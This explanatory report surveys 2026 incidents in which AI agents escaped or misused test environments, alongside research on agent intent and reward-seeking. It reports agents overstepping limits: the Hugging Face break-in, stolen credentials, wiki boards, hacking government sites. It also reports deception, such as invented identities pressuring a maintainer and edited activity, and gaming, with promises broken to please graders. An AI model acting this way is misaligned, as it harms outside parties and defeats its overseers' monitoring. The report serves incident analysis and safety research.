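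### How separate agents became a group

The tests that resumed on 7 July ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Only about 1,200 of them used the main new board between 8 and 13 July, and most of those were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and the test's creators suspect that many of these cannot be solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that could not finish its task and had a large budget left kept looking for something else to try, and the store was one of the few things it could reach.

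The agent that started the main board later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. On 8 July it discovered that it could leave short messages in the store, using only the permissions it needed to install software. About seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. It had not found a smaller board that other agents had set up elsewhere in the store about five hours before the request. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total was over 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly ten a minute. One person spending thirty seconds on each would have needed 73 eight-hour days to read them.

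Normally, when an agent's budget runs out, the other agents lose whatever it has found out, but the board changed this. About ten hours after the first request, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and much more of its budget left. Greenblatt calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

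PHASEONE[big] then divided up the work by sending out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Some agents had the job of finding others with little budget left and recruiting them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own test runs. The results stayed on the board after the recruits had stopped.

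Hundreds of agents were now writing to a board that had no administrator, and they developed rules for it as they went along. An agent could claim a piece of work as its "owner", or post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from interfering. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not reply. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to upload the file. The teammate looked up how agents had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, got no objection and uploaded its copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none of them answered.

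Some habits spread by imitation, and others seem to have started more than once. On 9 July, an agent set up the first personal mailbox but never received a message in it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and within a day others were copying it. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 did so that day. Some agents that found the board after 13 July also took up signing, so the practice outlasted the agents that had introduced it.

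Greenblatt thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with a very long run. He also cautions that the investigators had to rely on an AI model to read most of the material, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The agents also failed often, duplicating work, ignoring holds and overwriting one another's files.

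### From the break-in to the disclosure

The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face account keys exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. In total, about 700 took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

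Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended them, but don't know which. OpenAI was still unaware of the attack, so this is very unlikely to have been a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to autonomous AI agents. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. The agents were OpenAI's, but Hugging Face did not know that, and OpenAI did not know that they had attacked anyone.

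OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about unusual account activity inside its research network. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours before that, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while dealing with the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own evidence. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

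OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models. Staff later found one more version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Where each warning stopped

The table sorts the chances that OpenAI missed by what happened to the information.

| Date (2026) | What was there to notice | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents' notes in the store | Nobody is known to have looked for two weeks | Recorded but unread |
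| 26 May | The board, and forbidden internet access | A team saw both; leaders were unaware of the board in July | Seen but not understood, or understood but not passed on |
| 26 May | Agents using strangers' Hugging Face keys | OpenAI describes no reaction at the time | Recorded but unread |
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Responders identified the board and let the run continue | Probably understood but not passed on |
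| 5 July | Agents' administrator control of the store | Staff repaired the store and resumed tests | Seen but not understood |
| 8–13 July | The second board and the attack, in the agents' transcripts | Nobody is known to have read them until after the attack | Recorded but unread |
| 17 July | News of an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents | OpenAI asked about its own data | Seen but not understood |

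OpenAI did not miss any of these chances because it lacked records. The investigators estimate that they had records of over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July, although the transcripts they received had no times for individual actions, many were missing small pieces, and agents had altered parts of some.

Much of the trouble was that nobody read the records. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". SC Media reports that OpenAI has since had to search more than seven billion log entries. The transcripts would have been a better place to start, because the agents wrote openly about the board in their reasoning traces, typically with lines like "We've found other agents!" Suppose that OpenAI launched 50,000 agents and 1,200 of them used the board. A random sample of 100 transcripts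 would then have had a 91% chance of including at least one from an agent that used it (1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰). An automatic filter could have searched even the longest transcripts for mentions of other agents.

OpenAI had automatic monitors that read reasoning traces, but it mostly used them on its employees' coding agents rather than on research runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the systems in place failed to alert the researchers running the test. The company says that its present monitor would have caught the early activity and called the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though an incident is much easier to catch when one already knows what it looked like. A warning also has to change what people do, and the responders who received the 27 June alert, two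 weeks before the breach, let the run continue.

The failure on 5 July is harder to blame on anyone. The responders found a compromised server, closed the hole and cancelled the credentials, as a good security team would. That might well have been enough against a human intruder, but here the cause was a test that OpenAI was about to restart. Someone would have had to ask why agents on separate tasks were all using the same stolen access. That is a question about how the models behave, and the people who study that may not have been involved. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part when a model misbehaves, and to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

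Because the knowledge was scattered, the incident has no single detection delay. Agents first got from the store to the internet on 26 May. If the team that saw forbidden internet access around that date could have stopped it, the delay was close to zero. The delay was 32 days if measured to the responders of 27 June, and 54 days if measured to the alert after which OpenAI finally stopped the runs.

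One warning fits none of the four kinds, because the people who gave it understood the problem and told the right people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes another passage of the story, in which the executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed. Nothing in the published passages suggests that the two knew about the message board, so their warning was about monitoring in general.

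Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that receive a severe alert have thirty minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run would continue unless somebody decided to stop it. The new rule would probably have stopped it on 27 June, if the staff on call had been willing to delay a test that executives wanted finished.

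## Unnoticed on other people's networks: wikis, public websites and outside systems

OpenAI could have read its own agents' transcripts, but the owner of an outside website sees only requests and edits, each with an internet address and perhaps a name that the visitor made up. In 2026, agents from several companies used or attacked systems whose owners had no connection to them, and some of those owners found out only months later.

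### A message board on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that people had edited only about twenty times in the past decade. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen were searching the internet for stray agents when they found thousands of messages from agents on the wiki. They published their findings on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They believe these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

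The agents were taking a timed test of web research, usually with five questions. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then 43 and a half minutes of "downtime" in which it could search and prepare without knowing what would come next. For a later question it had about 65 seconds, so an answer that another agent had already found was very useful. OpenAI meant the agents to read the web but not write to it, and they got around that restriction. The researchers can't tell whether the test was part of the models' training, because they have only the posts, not the reasoning traces.

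The agents' first known attempt to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, on a site other than DseWiki. They made their first successful edit to DseWiki on 24 May, and began by posting lists of links useful for their tasks. According to Willison, a human moderator noticed the new pages on 2 June and removed them as spam.

The agents kept posting, and on 16 June their activity jumped and they began writing to one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. In the following week they made about 13,000 edits, more than one a minute, on a site that normally got two a year. By 19 June an agent had noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents made backup pages to survive the deletions. Some also posed as moderators or tried to tamper with the site. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and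 Satter for Reuters, reports that Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the tampering a hacking attempt and that OpenAI disputed this.

Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. Another wave of visits came from 33 OpenAI-linked addresses on 26 June. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the board and probably shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing would be a strange coincidence. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode and called it misalignment.

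If the inference is right, OpenAI detected the activity 28 days after the first successful edit. The people who run the wiki waited much longer for an explanation. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts it, said in September that OpenAI had still not been in touch.

It also means that people at OpenAI knew about one unauthorised message board six days before the on-call responders identified another, in the company's own software store. In a post quoted in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki at the time. She may be right, since publicity might have forced a wider investigation. But the June responders knew about a message board on their own network and let the test continue, so knowledge alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

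### What the moderator saw

The moderator saw the agents' activity three months before the researchers did, and had access to the same pages. About half of the agents gave themselves names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The agents did not try to write in code.

On 2 June, though, "spam" was a sensible conclusion. The explicit messages between agents came two weeks later, and until then the pages were mostly lists of links, as spam on old wikis usually is. The visitors' addresses wouldn't have resolved the question either. Most belonged to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which rents computers to many customers, and an Azure address doesn't show which customer is using it.

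It is unclear whether the moderator thought differently by late June, because Reuters could not reach the wiki's operator. The response didn't change, though. The operator spent hours deleting pages, as someone with a spam problem would. Someone who suspected a runaway AI test would look for the company running it, which could stop it at the source. The outside researchers, who were looking for agents, inferred that it was a test because the posts came at superhuman speed and dwelt on the sort of technical question that AI companies use in tests.

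### How many posts, and how many agents

Reports of the episode give different totals, partly because they count different things. The researchers' total of about 18,000 posts covers everything they found, across several sites. For DseWiki alone, ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives nearly 17,000 edits, 98.5% of them from Azure, while Reuters gives a looser figure of "more than 15,000". The researchers released a smaller dataset of 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages, according to TechSpot. They left out anything they took to be human, except the moderators' deletions, but nobody has published a full explanation of how the figures differ. All the figures may be slightly low because DseWiki doesn't record edits of 64 characters or fewer.

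The number of agents is even less certain, and only OpenAI could say what it was. The dataset contains 3,103 names, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives 3,700. Neither figure is a count of agents, because one agent can sign with several names and several agents can share a name.

### More sites

Within days of the first report, other people were finding similar messages elsewhere. Reuters reviewed results that six sets of investigators had shared or published, and those it spoke to agreed on more than ten further sites (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18. Von Arx's group counted 23 credible finds, including some made by others. Reuters could not check every claim, and the investigators used different methods,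 mostly matching text or usernames from the German wiki with text elsewhere. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there," and the tallies are better read as lower limits than as competing estimates.

The sites were mostly small and old. They included wikis about games, a hobbyist site about text-editing software, the personal sites of two Polish technology workers, and the school chemistry wiki. A Massachusetts teacher had set up the chemistry wiki in 2008, and it got close to thirty edits between May and July. None of these owners replied to Reuters, so they may have missed the edits, or seen them and not been concerned.

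Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam, which seems fair for most of these sites. But it was not always harmless. Fortune reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and in doing so copied a stranger's access key into a log that anyone could read. OpenAI told Reuters that it had not yet found anything else in its review as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, but it does not answer Reuters' question about how many sites the agents had used.

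### Ordinary questions, government websites

Later in September it emerged that agents doing this kind of research had also tried to break into websites. Transluce, a research lab that studies the oversight of AI, had examined public records from a web-security service that agents were using to reach pages they otherwise couldn't. Its 23 September report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), described three attempted hacks and linked two of them to the agents from the German wiki. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI confirmed all four cases, according to a New York Times story summarised in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026).

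A week later, Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two more. The table lists all six.

| Date (2026) | Site | What it holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico | A digital library | Attempts apparently failed |
| 28 May | Data USA | Employment and education data | Attempts apparently failed |
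| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | Historical records, including divorces from 1905 to 1911 | Attempts apparently failed; link to OpenAI uncertain |
| 17 June | US Department of Education | School statistics | One crude attempt failed |
| 18 June | Australia's Medicare statistics service | Health-spending data | Agent reached aggregate data and some non-public files |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Public-health data | Attempts apparently failed |

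In the American case, Cable and colleagues identified a likely task, which matches a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web-search problems from Google. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors in 2017–2018 relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Answering it requires eight numbers, two for each state. Agents made more than 200,000 requests to the department's site on 17 June, presumably because a great many were working on the same question. More than 10,000 of these requests carried a tag beginning with "oai".

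A department spokesperson said afterwards that it had seen no effect on its services. Transluce had told the department about the attempted hack on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. OpenAI was also unaware of the incidents at the education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, when they took place, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). With the German wiki, someone at the operator apparently noticed after four weeks, but in this case outsiders working from other companies' public logs may have known before either the department or OpenAI did.

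The Medicare case is the only one of the six in which an agent seems to have obtained something it shouldn't have, and this is disputed. Albanese said the agent got around blocks that had repeatedly stopped it. But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that a news site examined archived copies of the portal and found that its code sent visitors to the data without asking them to log in. The agent may have just followed that route. Neither the government nor OpenAI has released the agent's logs, which would probably settle the dispute. Australian authorities say there is no sign that anyone reached patients' records.

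Transluce found no case in its own data of agents obtaining non-public information. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a security company's 48-hour review of public evidence, reports that agents did get into staging environments, which are copies of websites that developers use to test changes. It also reports that some records were erased or out of reach, so public evidence alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data. The two findings are compatible because each team could see only the traffic that passed through services with public logs.

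Cable and colleagues trace the activity in the logs back to 6 March with some confidence, and to November 2025 with much less. The early agents seem only to have looked things up. By March they were working around limits on their access, and by May they were attempting hacks. Cable and colleagues say this is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over successive training runs but doesn't prove it, because stronger models or harder questions could produce the same pattern. The traffic collapsed on the day the wiki posts stopped, but similar requests appeared as late as 16 September, nearly two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

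### Security tests that reached real people

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. The agents had to find a protected piece of data inside the simulation. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

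Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts and files from earlier runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

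That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look innocent. The maintainer still refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance.

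The maintainer could refuse the suspicious code without knowing that the contributor was an AI agent. But a refusal ends only one attempt, and the agent was considering a new identity. It stopped because AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so staff took at most about three days to detect it.

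AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed but broke the rules anyway. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and a few systems they could not (OpenAI, 2026), but did not specify how they could use the open internet. AISI is unsure how far the agent realised that its targets were real people.

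The same OpenAI statement describes a case at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular believed the models had no internet access and told them so, but a configuration error had connected them. The made-up target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the test, then found and used credentials for it. The site's owner had no reason to expect this. Irregular has found no damage beyond the site's own data.

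The three incidents that Anthropic found in its old transcripts and one that Meta disclosed came from a similar mistake. Both companies had accidentally connected tests to the internet, says Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He points out that OpenAI's agents escaped containment on their own and that AISI deliberately gave its agents outside access, so the cases have little in common technically. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says. That is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general security monitoring caught the problem, though it had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

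### Whether the task explains the behaviour

One could reasonably argue that the agents in the Hugging Face attack hacked because OpenAI had set them a hacking test, and make the same argument about the incidents at AISI and Irregular. On this view, a model that is meant to attack and has its safeguards off may attack the wrong target, and the remedy is to build better test environments.

The wiki and the government websites don't fit this explanation. According to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), those agents were doing "relatively mundane data collection" and turned to hacking techniques when they had trouble getting the data. Mowshowitz thinks this should put an end to the "you told it to hack" defence, and it does at least show that agents can turn to hacking without being given a hacking task.

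It is unclear how common the behaviour is in ordinary work. The research tasks were about harmless subjects, but they appear to have been tests or training exercises, in which agents are scored on hard questions with fixed answers. None of these incidents involved an agent doing a job for a paying customer. Hacking was also rare within the incidents. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests carried an attack, and at the Department of Education, Cable and colleagues report one attempt among more than 200,000 requests. The attempts were crude, and most failed. The agents in security tests did much more damage when they got out of their test environments, perhaps because they had tools and instructions for hacking.

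Nearly all the research cases come from OpenAI's agents. This could reflect a fault in the company's training, or it could be because its agents left an unusual number of public traces and people went looking for more of the same. In October, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reported that models from three other families, MiniMax, GLM and Grok, had tried to get past a US environmental agency's registration and bot checks during benchmark runs. None of the attempts was confirmed to have succeeded. On the same day, the volunteers described a series of searches through five archives of old newspapers, which may have been another agent task. They could not identify the model or who was running it.

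## What an agent's intent is, and why its instructions do not settle it

The agents that tried to break into government statistics sites had instructions to look up figures. Whether they "intended" to hack depends on what "intended" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow program and gives it a script that times the program on twenty sample inputs. The agent stores the correct outputs for those twenty inputs. The script then measures a huge speedup, but the program is as slow as ever on any other input. In its final message, the agent writes that it added a cache of past answers because users often repeat their queries.

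| Sense of "intent" | In this example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction given | Make the program faster | The operator's prompt |
| The goal pursued in this run | Get a low number from the timing script | The agent's actions, read together |
| The disposition that training left | Do whatever seems likely to score well | Comparisons across many runs |
| The reason the agent states | Users repeat their queries | The closing message or the reasoning trace |

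An agent's goal applies to a single run, but its disposition comes from the model and is shared by every agent running on that model. If the engineer had mentioned that a colleague would read the code line by line, the same disposition might have produced a real improvement, because that would have been the way to score well. So an operator who correctly identifies an agent's goal in one run can still be wrong about its goal in the next.

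In most ordinary work, the four agree closely enough that nobody needs to distinguish them. People get used to inferring the goal from the instruction, which is the only one of the four that the operator writes.

### Whether a model can intend anything

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* that ascribing aims is a way of predicting behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its chips or from its program, but either would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will pick a sensible move. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts what a system does, the system really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

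John Searle, another American philosopher, thought there was much more to it. People call a dry lawn thirsty, but the lawn doesn't want water the way a person does. The objection is stronger for language models than for lawns or chess computers, because models learn from human writing and produce sentences about wanting things whether or not they want anything.

Many researchers who write about models' motives accept at least part of this objection. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for internal features that shape what a model writes, and says it does not mean that models have "felt desires or intentions in the way humans do". In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the current vocabulary is holding the science back. He prefers "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a model that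 influence its actions.

Most of the practical problem is the same on either view. Suppose a security engineer has just revoked a key that an agent was using, and needs to know whether the agent will look for another. A follower of Dennett would say the agent wants the data behind the key, while a follower of Searle would say the system contains a process that keeps generating attempts to reach the data. Both would expect another attempt and check the same logs. They would still disagree about whether the agent deserves blame, but the engineer doesn't need to resolve that question.

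Dennett's method runs into trouble with agents because several aims may fit everything an agent has done so far but lead to different predictions about what it will do next. A chess computer doesn't raise this problem, because there is one obvious aim to ascribe to it. The problem has little to do with consciousness.

### Why training leaves the disposition open

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a passing score. A scorer that checks only the result cannot reward one motive over another when both lead to the same result.

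In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right. Getting the coin and running right earned the same reward during training, so the difference showed only when the researchers moved the coin.

The usual fix is to vary the training. If the coin appears in different places, running right stops working and training removes the habit. But this fix may fail against reward-seeking, which is a learned tendency to do whatever the model expects its grader to reward. ("Grader" here includes scorers and any other automatic judge of the model's work.) Wherever the developer moves the coin, a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will get it. That model earns the same reward as one that does what the developer intended, so training does not correct it.

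A model that aims to score well with its grader will act differently from one that aims to do what its developer wants when the grader rewards something else and the model can tell. In one hand-picked example from testing, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Developers try to keep such conflicts out of training because they amount to faulty grading, so the first clear one may appear when the model is doing real work for someone.

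An operator who did not develop the model is in a worse position, because they may know nothing about the graders used to train it. Reward-seeking is also only one possible motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find several similar motives about as plausible, and that these carry different risks.

### Measuring reward-seeking

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published a way to create separating cases deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking causally, as how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. This definition avoids the dispute between Dennett and Searle because it requires only that something in the model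 works like a belief.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs through further training. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what people or graders prefer and never how an AI behaves, so that the model would have no behaviour to copy. Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would have been simplest, but a model might not believe it or might recognise a test. The researchers had tried this first, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

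The beliefs came in opposing pairs. One copy of the model might learn that OpenAI's grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python and that users prefer ordinary loops, while a second copy learned the reverse. If the beliefs left out users' preferences, the result would be ambiguous, because a model told only that the grader rewards the compact style might assume that users like it too and adopt it to please them.

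The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate of the same style when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and about zero for one that ignores both.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the full results for four versions of o3, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Testing each of the six pairs on three matters of coding style, in both directions, required 36 retrained copies of each version. On average over 14 coding tests, later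 versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party was on the other side. Preferences between the other three parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than looping, which harms nobody. An agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish its coding task. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, over about 300 runs per condition.

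| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed very little. Nearly all of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This would make sense if the late version already expected graders to care mostly about finished tasks. A second test, which pressured the agent to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

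In one run that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, the agent wrote in its reasoning trace that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then wrote that the grader runs automatic tests, which an honest refusal would fail, and decided to make a promise and break it. It never told the supervisor this. A supervisor who saw only the promise would have been wrong about the agent's goal in that run, and reading the trace would have corrected the mistake.

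Traces are not always so informative. On a separate set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of runs but acted to please one in 39–42%, so in some runs they must have acted on the grader's preference without mentioning a grader. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading a model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training runs where the model had written nothing about it.

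To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly. Another check went less well, because a model that the researchers had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attributed this to weak training of that model.

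The o3 result comes from one training run of one model family, on mostly short tasks, and from versions that OpenAI never released in that form. Retraining on thousands of invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. The only attempt at replication discussed here failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This failure is hard to interpret. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that the documents didn't work. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* make a model more reward-seeking, but how often it does is unknown.

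### Why varied training might make it worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to explain why some dispositions spread during training and others die out. Its mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures behind it. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

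For example, suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can earn a reward up to 1,000 times, and so can the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward at most ten times, while the general strategy can still earn one 1,000 times.

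An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be, and the relation is roughly linear when both are on logarithmic scales.

Moving the coin around is still the right way to get rid of "run right", but if the prediction holds, the same variety would give an advantage to reward-seeking, the one shortcut that moving the coin cannot expose. The prediction might also help to explain the Olmo result, if Olmo's training was narrower than o3's, but nobody has shown that. "Doing what the user meant" also works across many environments, and variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over it. Which of the two an agent learns therefore depends largely on how often graders reward something other than what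 the user meant.

### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning traces and actions from millions of past training and test runs. It found that cheating had increased over the runs that produced the models involved. Most of the cheating was fairly minor, such as finding answers on public websites, but two of the cases OpenAI describes went further.

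In one of them, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got round the restriction, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. In the other, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gave itself powers over the machine that nobody had meant it to have, and changed the time. It followed its instruction exactly, and a person looking only at the finished post would have passed it too. The problem was its method, which did not affect the reward.

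This kind of out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more common over part of one training run behind the model that drove the attack. The rise alone doesn't prove that rewards caused it, because a more capable model would also find more things to probe. But OpenAI found cases in which the probing had earned a reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behavior.

The overall rate of improvised contact between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as giving another agent data it should not have had, rose sharply. This kind still seems to have been uncommon, since OpenAI enlarged the scale of its graph to show the rise. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes that they carried the habit over to runs in which the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent would leave a note in a shared place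 as a reminder to itself or to test a system. Another agent would find the note, conclude that another agent was there, and reply.

OpenAI made these findings by searching for behaviour it already knew about, using methods it had improved since the attack. Even so, they strongly suggest that the message board that appeared in July had precursors. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed agents to probe networks or contact strangers, but its training had rewarded both.

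### How a goal shifts during a run

A disposition can stay the same for a whole run while the goal changes. The instruction is at the top of the record that the model rereads in each round, and below it the record fills with failed attempts, error messages and the model's own plans. After a few hundred rounds, most of what the model reads is its own earlier work.

An impossible task makes this worse, because nothing the agent does will end the run with a pass. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept going for a long time and eventually tried to attack the software store to get online, but the attack failed. Over the run, its goal changed from completing a spreadsheet to breaking through a network restriction, through steps that each followed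 sensibly from the one before.

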